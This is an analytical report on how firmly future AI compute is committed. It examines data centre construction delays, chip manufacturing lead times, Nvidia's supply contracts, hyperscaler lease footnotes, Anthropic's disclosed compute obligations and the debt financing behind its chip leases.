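In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that half of the American data centre capacity planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used data from the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline expected roughly 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. If that were right, the pipeline described above would be an unreliable guide to future capacity.

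SemiAnalysis disputes both numbers. By its count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites, not counting outside developers' projects. It also argues that the missing projects were never realistic candidates for 2026. One company announced a 5 GW campus in Texas that would start with 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid had reached 410 GW by April, nearly five times the state's record demand. Cancelling such a project doesn't reduce equipment orders, because the developer never placed any.

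Over the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for North American sites that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent from developers. This stability doesn't show that developers met their own targets, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted the dates it thought too optimistic. The firm also sells its model, and outsiders cannot check it. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that they do not explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

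SemiAnalysis itself documents serious delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 100 MW to the neocloud Nebius by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, although DataOne had promised it in four.

Epoch AI's record supports a position between the two, though closer to SemiAnalysis. In June it expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to open that month, but they opened around October. It also expected the first Goodnight building to open in June, and now expects it in December. Abilene seems to have met the 1 November date that Epoch AI gave in June, and none of these sites has been cancelled. Sites that already have walls and equipment tend to open two to six months late, or a year or more late if they lack power. Cancellations are widespread only among projects that have been announced but not started, which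 were never committed compute.

### What an owner can still stop

Developers build these campuses in phases, so they can stop between them. Abilene's eight buildings, of 103 MW each, came into service over 13 months. If Oracle had halted work halfway through, it would still have had a working data centre of half the size. Of the 9.7 GW due at the eight large sites, more than 4 GW was still bare ground or foundations in the most recent images of those areas, which mostly date from the first half of 2026. This includes nine of the eleven buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin and fourteen at New Carlisle. Builders have probably made progress since, but these are the parts that a company could drop most cheaply.

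Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, and by May 2026 it was preparing the ground again for a new design with nine buildings. The pause delayed the project by more than a year but did not end it. Capacity can also still be built after a tenant withdraws. For example, OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

Once a data centre's shell is built, the owner can still save about two thirds of the total cost by leaving it empty. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power.

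Power supply commitments are harder to abandon. SemiAnalysis has heard that buyers of on-site generators now routinely pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which is three or four years long. If a few companies dropped out, the next customers would take their slots and the equipment would still get built, but perhaps not if most companies cut back at once. In central Ohio, data centres must also pay the utility AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the demand they have reserved, even if they use less, under a tariff mentioned in Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Because much of the power bill is already fixed, owners there have more reason to install the chips.

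Owners don't have to fill these buildings with chips. The compute figures for 2027 and 2028 assume that owners will buy enough chips to use all the power, and that Epoch AI has guessed the right chips. That guess matters a lot. When Epoch AI revised its estimates for Google's Cedar Rapids site in December, expected power rose by a factor of 2.2 but expected compute rose by a factor of 3.7, which implies that the assumed chips changed as well as the size of the site. Power capacity limits how much compute a site can hold, and an owner short of cash could stay far below that limit for years. Empty buildings with a power supply would still shorten a recovery, because a company that resumed buying would have to wait only for chips.

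## How long chips take to make, and who takes the place of a buyer who withdraws

A company with a building and power ready still has to wait for chips. Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to a research cluster, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for the H100. A cut in orders is also slow to take effect, because a buyer who stops ordering today will keep receiving chips for about half a year.

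### From wafer to server

Manufacturing takes up most of that time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. It builds the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, which usually take three to five months. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Making a stack from a bare wafer takes about six months, so memory is often the slowest part to make, even when there is no shortage.

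Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a single base, which takes a month or two, including testing. Server makers need several more weeks to assemble, test and ship the racks. All these times are rules of thumb for an order that goes straight into production. In a shortage, the order first has to wait in a queue, which can take longer than the manufacturing.

Nvidia's inventory gives a rough idea of how much is in production or waiting to be sold. At the end of July 2026 the company held $31.6 billion of inventory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the goods it sold that quarter had cost it $24.1 billion. That was enough inventory for almost four months of sales at that rate. The ratio was nearly the same three months earlier, even though Nvidia was building up stock for the launch of its Vera Rubin systems. If customers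 were quietly taking fewer chips, inventory would probably be growing faster than sales.

### From delivery to use

The neocloud CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. The first Vera Rubin systems also went into service quickly. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Nvidia started shipping them in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius when Nvidia published its results in November. But suppliers give the first systems of a new generation special attention, and Nvidia did not disclose how many it had shipped.

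Epoch AI assumes a longer delay worldwide, of one or two quarters. One reason is that Nvidia may record a sale when its chips reach a server maker, so the delay includes assembly and shipping as well as installation. If the delay was one quarter, Epoch AI's reference case, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, compared with about 12 million if it was two.

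Between 4 and 8 million H100e had therefore been sold but were not yet in use. If all chip sales had stopped on the last day of 2025, running compute would still have grown by 25% with a one-quarter delay and by 67% with a two-quarter delay. If sales grow 2.5 times again in 2026, the amount sold but not yet in use at the end of this year will be about 11 million H100e with the shorter delay and 20 million with the longer one. Buyers have already paid for most of these chips, or owe the money, so nearly all of them should enter service unless they are waiting for power.

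### How long it takes to expand the factories

The faster way for chip makers to raise output is to put new tools into an existing factory, which Epoch AI estimates takes about two years. The tools, many of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install them and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level. Building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Construction alone took about two and a half years for the average American chip factory between 2010 and 2020, and Epoch AI puts it at around three years for TSMC's site in Arizona. Permits and preparation can add years.

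The chips made in 2027 and most of 2028 will therefore come from factories and tools that chip makers have already built or ordered. The next table shows roughly when a cut made at the start of 2027 would begin to reduce the compute entering service, if there is no queue for chips and making and installing them takes six months to a year.

| What companies cut in January 2027 | Lead time | When less compute enters service |
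|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | About half a year, plus installation | Second half of 2027 |
| New tools for existing factories | About 2 years, plus making and installing the chips | Second half of 2029 |
| New leading-edge factories | 4 to 5 years, plus making and installing the chips | Late 2031 or 2032 |

If buyers and chip makers cut at the same time, the lack of new factories would limit supply only after demand recovered, because the existing factories would have spare capacity until then. Suppose that buyers halve their chip orders in 2027 and restore them in 2029, and that chip makers order no new tools in between. The existing factories could meet the restored orders, but if buyers wanted more wafers than before the cut, they would have to wait until about 2031. In the meantime, more compute could come only from better chip designs.

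New factories matter more than they used to. Epoch AI expected that chip makers could meet demand by upgrading existing factories until AI developers needed about $300 billion of computing hardware. Nvidia's data centre sales alone now run at more than $400 billion a year, so the industry has probably passed that point. If so, growth around 2030 will depend on new factories whose construction has to start about now.

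Suppliers have good reason to be cautious, since a factory costs nearly as much when idle as when running, and memory makers had a glut in 2022 and 2023. Some customers therefore share the risk. Nvidia has signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more production of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. The agreements cover expansion at existing factories, which is quicker than building new ones.

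### The queue for chips

When buyers want more chips than factories can make, a buyer's withdrawal lets the others get their chips sooner. Suppose suppliers can ship 100 units a quarter, customers order 130 a quarter, and there is a backlog of 200 units. If customers with a fifth of the orders drop out, the others still order 104 units a quarter, so deliveries stay at 100.

The backlog of orders protects total deliveries very well against trouble at one company, but only for a limited time against a fall in investment across the industry. If all customers halve their new orders, to 65 units a quarter, suppliers can keep shipping 100 units a quarter for almost six quarters by working through the backlog. If customers also cancel half of the orders already waiting, the backlog lasts less than three quarters.

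Most signs suggest that the queue of buyers is long. In the three months to July 2026, for example, Dell's AI server revenue was just over a quarter of its AI server orders. But some of Dell's customers may just have been waiting for Vera Rubin. Buyers who expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, and then cancel the surplus once supply improves. A backlog is therefore least reliable when other buyers withdraw, because their withdrawal frees up supply.

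Rental prices are better evidence, because customers pay them for capacity they are using now. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so a rise this large points to a real shortage, at least in the spring. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, had said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

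In one deal from that period, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, rented out its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, rather than keep it for its own models. Anthropic took all of it, plus part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Even if the part of Colossus 2 was as large as the whole of Colossus 1, the maximum rent would come to $25,000 a year per H100e, close to the price of buying an H100 in 2025. The rent also covers the building and power, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. Still, compute that a developer gives up in such a market doesn't stay idle for long.

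### Who stands next in line

Nvidia's finance chief said about half of its data centre business comes from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, 2026). These customers, which include neoclouds, industrial companies and governments, spent $47.5 billion in the October quarter, while hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

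If the hyperscalers cut their purchases by a fifth, the other customers would have to buy 25% more to fill the gap. Those customers bought 18% more in the October quarter than in the July quarter, so at that pace they might fill it within half a year. If the hyperscalers halved their purchases, the others would have to buy 63% more, which would take about nine months at the same pace.

That calculation is too optimistic, because the two groups are not independent. Nvidia lists hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds among the sources of demand in the second group. *AI资本局* (赵) reports that CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year contracts under which customers, including Microsoft, pay whether or not they use the capacity. If Microsoft stopped signing such contracts, CoreWeave would soon have less reason to order chips.

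Many of the possible replacements are also short of money. Nvidia's finance commentary describes AI clouds and model makers as "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Nvidia has therefore started guaranteeing leases for some of them and sharing revenue with others. In a credit squeeze, these customers might still want chips but be unable to pay.

A replacement buyer also needs a powered building for the chips. If Microsoft or Meta withdrew, the next buyer might not have one ready, and the chips would sit in a warehouse. Taking over a whole site avoids this problem, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1 and Microsoft did next to OpenAI's campus at Abilene. The queue of buyers can therefore keep chip deliveries steady while the amount of compute in use falls behind, unless the company that withdraws also gives up its buildings.

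### Room to cut prices

Once the queue is gone, chip makers can try to keep their factories busy by cutting prices. Nvidia has plenty of room to do so. It reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) of 74.8% in the October quarter, so a product that sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If Nvidia had sold the same goods at half the price, its operating profit for the quarter would still have been almost $20 billion, instead of $77.5 billion.

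A 20% price cut would let buyers get 25% more chips for the same money, or the same number for 20% less. Owners who already have empty buildings would benefit most. Chips and servers make up about 56% of the cost of a new data centre, so a 20% cut in server prices would lower the total by only 11%. The saving would probably be smaller still, because Nvidia doesn't make every part of a server.

Prices are currently under upward pressure. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, but discounts are probably not the reason. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If Nvidia's selling prices stay the same, a drop in the margin from 74.8% to 71.5% means that its costs per unit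 have risen by about 13%. More expensive memory therefore raises the price of compute now and leaves less room for a price cut later.

Nvidia has made one concession that is a little like a discount, by giving longer payment terms to some financially strong customers that signed large agreements covering several quarters. This raised the average time customers took to pay to 60 days in the July quarter, from 45 days in the quarter before. The longer terms may be a sign of weakness, since a seller with a long queue of buyers should not need to offer them, or they may be a fair trade for firmer orders.

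Nvidia's supply contracts make it more likely to cut prices in a slump than if it bought its parts month by month, though it might instead make fewer chips to protect its margin. If it has to pay for the memory anyway, any sale that covers the remaining costs is better than none, and chips lose value quickly once a new generation is on sale.

### Nvidia's own commitments and who would take the loss

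Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory, and to $390 billion in October. The finance commentary gives the July total by fiscal year. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 is nearly the same as calendar 2027.

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments, July 2026 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 92 |
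| 2028 | 87 |
| 2029 | 88 |
| 2030 and later | 12 |

The $92 billion was due within six months. The goods Nvidia sells in those two quarters will cost it about $66 billion, based on its reported results for the first and its forecast for the second. Unless much of the difference is advance payment for factory capacity, Nvidia was planning to build up inventory for further growth.

Less of the following year was under contract. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 to about 75% in November. That implies revenue of about $740 billion and, at a gross margin of 71.5%, costs of about $210 billion. The $87 billion contracted in July would cover about two fifths of those costs. The share is probably higher now, after another $111 billion of net commitments. Nvidia has secured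 a good part of the components for 2027, but a contract for memory does not oblige anyone to buy the finished chips.

卜, in *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露*, points out that investors can read the memory contracts as confidence in future orders or as protection against a shortage. Both readings are probably right. The difference would matter in a downturn, when a lot would depend on how much Nvidia has paid in advance and on what terms it can cancel.

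The commitments are large even for a company growing this fast. 赵 cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia's inventory and purchase commitments in January 2026 together equalled about 32% of the revenue analysts expected for the coming year, up from 15% to 20% in the past. The October commitments alone equal about 53% of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because more than a third of the July commitments were for later years.

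If customers cancelled orders, Nvidia would probably take the first large loss. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in April 2025, when the American government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Its gross margin fell to about 60% that quarter and recovered to 72% the next. But the H20 was one product in a booming market, and Nvidia's other customers kept buying.

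Nvidia could absorb a much larger loss. If its revenue fell by half from the October level while its margin and operating expenses stayed the same, it would still earn about $34 billion a quarter before tax and interest. A year of those earnings would be enough to write off all the fiscal 2028 commitments in the July schedule. The loss would be harder to absorb if prices fell too.

A slump would also hit Nvidia through its customers. They owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July, and it has guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations for data centre projects. Nearly all of the guaranteed amount is for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI is to lease, where the first guarantees should take effect in fiscal 2029. *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that one item, which Nvidia's auditor had singled out in January as the hardest judgement in its audit, was growing faster than revenue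 by August.

Suppliers have less protection in later years. In the July schedule, Nvidia's commitments dropped to almost nothing after January 2029. New tools that a memory maker orders today will start producing around the end of 2028, so the July contracts would cover only their first weeks or months of output. They would cover almost none of the output of a new factory that opens in 2031. Unless newer contracts run longer, memory makers carry most of the risk of expansion. In that case, they would have good reason to stop building soon after orders weakened, years before the lost capacity reduced the supply of chips.

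## What company filings show has been promised

Nvidia has contracted for memory because it expects cloud companies to keep buying its chips. Many of those companies rely in turn on promises from frontier developers such as Anthropic. Companies listed on American stock markets have to disclose the largest of these promises in the notes to their accounts. The notes are the best public evidence of spending that a company cannot simply drop, but they give only dollars and dates, and converting those into compute requires several assumptions.

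### How accountants treat a promise

US accounting rules keep purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced off the balance sheet until the supplier or landlord delivers. For a leased data centre, delivery usually means the hall is finished, cooled and powered. Until then, the tenant reports the lease only in a footnote, as the plain sum of all future payments (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). At commencement, the tenant records an asset and a matching liability, which is smaller than the footnote figure because accountants discount payments due years later.

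Large cloud contracts often require the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity (known as take-or-pay). The customer reports that minimum as a purchase commitment, or as a lease if the contract gives it control of particular machines. The cloud company reports the same contract as part of its backlog, the revenue it still expects from signed contracts.

### What the hyperscalers have signed

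The figures below for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon come from their filings for 30 September 2026, which *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares. The Microsoft figure is the June figure that BTW Media reports. The table leaves out Oracle's purchase commitments. It also leaves out Microsoft's, because Microsoft's latest quarterly filing gives no total for them.

| Company | Purchase commitments (billion dollars) | Due soonest (billion dollars) | Leases not yet commenced (billion dollars) | Leases start |
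|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924 | 213 within 12 months | 131 | 2026 to 2031 |
| Meta | 455 | 167 by the end of 2027 | 356 | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Amazon | 254 | 78 by the end of 2027, for property and equipment only | 165 | Not stated |
| Microsoft | No current total | – | 329 (June) | By mid-2034 |
| Oracle | – | – | At most about 324 | By mid-2029 |

Sean's total for leases not yet commenced at the five companies is $1,304 billion. The Oracle figure is that total minus the other four companies' leases, and it is an upper limit because Microsoft's leases have grown since June.

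The purchase commitments are hard to compare because the companies count them differently. Alphabet includes open purchase orders and uses the maximum amount where a price or volume can vary. Meta counts only contracts it cannot cancel. Amazon uses the minimum amount and leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel.

Moody's counted $662 billion of leases at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the total at $1.09 trillion in August. The total has about doubled in nine months, a rate of 2.5 times a year, which matches the pace of additions to installed compute. Microsoft's leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the year to June 2026. A cut in investment might well appear in the lease footnote before it appears in capex, because a company that expects to need less space can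 stop signing leases long before it stops paying for servers.

Much less of the money is firmly committed for the next year. Amazon's contracts for property and equipment commit it to $63.9 billion in 2027, or 29% of its capex guidance for 2026. Alphabet's commitments for the year are $213 billion, slightly more than a year of capex at the third-quarter rate of $51.4 billion, but about $122 billion of that is mainly open purchase orders, probably due within the year. The other $91 billion or so is 44% of capex at that rate, and some of it is for energy and content. Both companies could therefore probably halve their capex in 2027 without breaking a long-term contract, though they would have to cancel or run down their orders for chips. This supports Amy Hood's statement that Microsoft keeps a lot of freedom to cut back.

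A smaller figure on Alphabet's balance sheet is better evidence of committed compute, because it covers work already under way. At the end of September, the company had $145 billion of assets still in construction or assembly, mostly technical infrastructure. That is more than the $132 billion it spent on capex in the first nine months of 2026. If Alphabet brought assets into service in the order it paid for them, each would enter service more than nine months after payment. The delay is probably shorter for servers and longer for buildings.

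### The $1.65 trillion that Nikkei called debt

In July 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that five American technology companies had $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities, eight times as much as about four years earlier. Nikkei compared this with the companies' reported debt of about $1.35 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*.

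*No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) rebuilds the total from the companies' filings, with $821 billion of leases not yet commenced and $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments. Leung agrees with the total but disputes calling it hidden debt. Nikkei compared these commitments, which are payable over as much as 30 years, with the $1.35 trillion the five companies already owe. Only $430 billion of that $1.35 trillion was borrowing, and the rest includes unpaid bills, taxes and services that customers have paid for in advance.

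Leung is right about the accounting. A borrower has already received the money and must repay it, whereas a buyer generally owes nothing until the supplier delivers. The commitments are more useful than debt for estimating future compute because they are mostly for things that have yet to arrive, while debt may have paid for chips that are already running. But they are also less certain than debt, because the buyer's obligation can disappear if the supplier fails.

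The total also counts only contracts, not spending plans, though buyers can cancel some of these contracts for a fee. Alphabet's next quarterly filing soon raised the total to $2.14 trillion.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies pay for the rest and depend on Anthropic's promises to pay them back. Anthropic had to disclose those promises when it filed to go public in October 2026.

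Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $266 billion, and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50 billion to $321 billion. After June, it signed or amended agreements that added about $245 billion. These measures overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice. Two Fortune articles gave different totals on the day Anthropic published the filing: up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and up to $750 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

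Anthropic's amendment of 10 November gave a single total of $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and supporting infrastructure. The next table follows the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Expected payments (billion dollars) | Average per year (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
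| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Half of the total therefore falls after 2030, too late to affect compute in the next four years.

The firmest commitment is the minimum of $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is to receive at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Together the three minimums average about $34 billion a year.

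The total excludes some likely purchases. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, but it leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations.

### From dollars to gigawatts

Converting the $70.7 billion into gigawatts requires a price for using 1 GW of AI compute for a year. Leasing chips directly is probably the cheapest way to get that compute. Epoch AI found roughly $35 billion of debt behind more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic, which comes to about $7 billion a year over a five-year lease. A one-gigawatt building and its power equipment would cost about $12 billion based on Epoch AI's estimates, or $0.8 billion a year over 15 years. Interest and electricity might add $2 billion a year, for a total of about $10 billion. A cloud company would also want a profit, so its price might be nearer $15 billion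 a year.

SpaceX charges far more per gigawatt. Its Colossus deal with Anthropic covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the company filing quoted in *SpaceX*, from the newsletter robonomics. If each GPU needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the $15 billion annual rent comes to $23 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt.

| Assumed price of 1 GW for a year | What the price represents | Capacity for $70.7 billion |
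|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Chips leased directly | 7.1 GW |
| $15 billion | A multi-year cloud contract | 4.7 GW |
| $33 billion | The SpaceX agreement, at its most expensive | 2.1 GW |

The mix of contracts narrows this range. An earlier amendment gave a total of $69.8 billion for the same 12 months. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classes about $45.8 billion of that as longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion as contracts that are conditional or that a party can end. The remaining $20 billion or so is probably rent paid to SpaceX, whose two agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At SpaceX's prices, $20 billion pays for 0.6 to 0.9 GW for a year. The other $51 billion pays for 3.4 to 5.1 GW at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic has therefore promised to pay for an average of roughly 4 to 6 GW over the year.

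Anthropic already uses much of this capacity. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. The promised payments are 1.8 times that rate, so at the same average price, Anthropic would have about 80% more compute than in the third quarter. It could also buy more at short notice, as it did that quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute at much higher prices.

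The gigawatts companies announce are a poor guide to what they have promised to buy. Anthropic announced agreements for up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon, but its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. At the prices above, that pays for about 1 GW at most. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper and the payments may rise over the ten years, but neither is likely to explain a fivefold gap. Most of the 5 GW appears to be capacity that Anthropic can buy but doesn't have to.

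### One campus, counted several times

A single campus can appear in the filings of several companies. Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $15 billion a year for five years to use a 1 GW campus, or $75 billion in total. The cloud company orders $26 billion of servers and leases the building for 15 years at $1.75 billion a year, which adds another $26 billion. The chip maker then orders $5 billion of memory and other parts. These promises total $132 billion, but they are all for the same 1 GW campus, which costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

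Industry-wide totals can easily include such duplicates. Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at five hyperscalers plus Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). If a hyperscaler orders a chip and Nvidia orders the memory for it, the total includes both orders. Hyperscalers also buy from one another and from neoclouds. Much of Meta's $455 billion, for example, is for cloud services from other companies, which need their own buildings and chips to provide those services.

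Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon's leases and equipment orders will supply part of the contracted capacity. Adding a developer's commitment to its cloud provider's backlog counts the same contract twice. An estimate of future compute can avoid double counting by using only one point in the chain, preferably chip deliveries or powered buildings.

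### Decades of the same capacity

The total cost of a lease depends on its length as well as the size of the building. At $1.75 billion a year per gigawatt, the hyperscalers' $1.3 trillion of leases would pay for 37 GW for 20 years or 75 GW for 10 years. Either is more than twice the 15 GW that the sites Epoch AI tracks should add by the end of 2028. But the filings give only a range of lease lengths, up to 20 years at Microsoft and 30 at Meta, so the capacity could be well above or below these figures. The buildings also open over a decade, and in most cases somebody still has to buy the chips.

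Energy contracts can last even longer. Some of Alphabet's run until 2054. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five years. Paying for the later years of a power contract keeps a site usable but adds no compute unless the tenant buys new chips.

Short leases can bind a tenant for longer than they appear to. GlobeSt (2026), citing Moody's research, reports that hyperscalers now often sign for five years instead of the traditional 10 to 15. In return, landlords typically want a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate them if the tenant stops using the building. Under US rules, the tenant includes in its lease payments only the amount it will probably owe under the guarantee. The lease footnote can therefore understate what it would cost to leave.

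### Payment depends on delivery

If a landlord finishes a building a year late, the tenant's payments usually start a year late. The total in the footnote stays the same, but the tenant goes without the computing power for that year. Late suppliers caused this kind of delay at Microsoft in October 2026.

Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's agreement with the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on the facility. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money it needs. Anthropic warned investors in its November amendment that capacity under contract could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lost their financing.

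According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in obligations that Anthropic had disclosed by early November was conditional or could be terminated. Such obligations make up 24% of the total but only 6% of the payments due in the first 12 months. Anthropic's near-term obligations are therefore much firmer than its later ones, although its suppliers could still deliver late.

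Anthropic has also kept some freedom over chips through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and places them in buildings that other companies run for it. It secures the building early and commits to most of the chips later, once it has a better idea of what it needs. A lease on one of these buildings is a firm commitment to space, but at first it may not commit anyone to buying compute.

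### Leaving, renegotiating and defaulting

An exit clause can make the committed amount much smaller than the headline figure. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX run into 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini. But either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027, after paying a little over $20 billion from October 2026 onwards.

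Even then, the world would lose no compute, because the chips are already running and SpaceX could use them itself or find another tenant. SpaceX can give notice too, so Anthropic might lose the capacity while demand was still high. But if a company cancels a building before construction starts, the compute may never exist.

Anthropic can probably afford the first year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, together about twice what it owes for the year. The share sale would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion before costs, on the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

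Whether Anthropic can cover its payments after that depends on its growth. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost it 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. If that ratio held, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate, to cover the average payments between late 2027 and 2030. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a pessimistic case, around the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. Its commitments have become far larger since then, so his remark is weak evidence of how cautious the company is now.

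If revenue fell short, Anthropic would probably try to renegotiate before it defaulted. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might accept later or smaller payments, because they own shares in Anthropic and would gain little from bankrupting a large customer. They could then postpone buildings they had not started and offer finished capacity to other customers. In a general slump, though, few others might want that capacity, and a supplier that had relied on Anthropic's contract to borrow would still have to repay its lenders. Some of those lenders are protected. For example, Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the $35 billion of TPU financing if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI.

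## Whether debt locks the building in or makes it fragile

Lenders are funding a growing share of AI compute. In June 2026 JPMorgan forecast that the world would spend about $5.5 trillion on AI and data centres by 2030, about $4.1 trillion of it borrowed, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). If lenders supply three quarters of the money, a cut in investment could start with them, even while developers still want more chips. How soon the cut affected installed compute would depend on how much the lenders had already paid out.

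### The loan for Anthropic's chips

In August 2026 Epoch AI described how lenders are paying for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the deal, with Blackstone and several global banks, and the lenders committed $34.5 billion. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only for one transaction). It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

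The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The average stage releases just over $2 billion, which pays for at least 60 MW of chips. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If deliveries stopped then, Anthropic would have about 70% of the racks, and the lenders would probably keep the remaining $10.5 billion.

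The debt has three parts, which carry different risks.

| Part | Amount (billion dollars) | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | None beyond the racks and Anthropic's payments |

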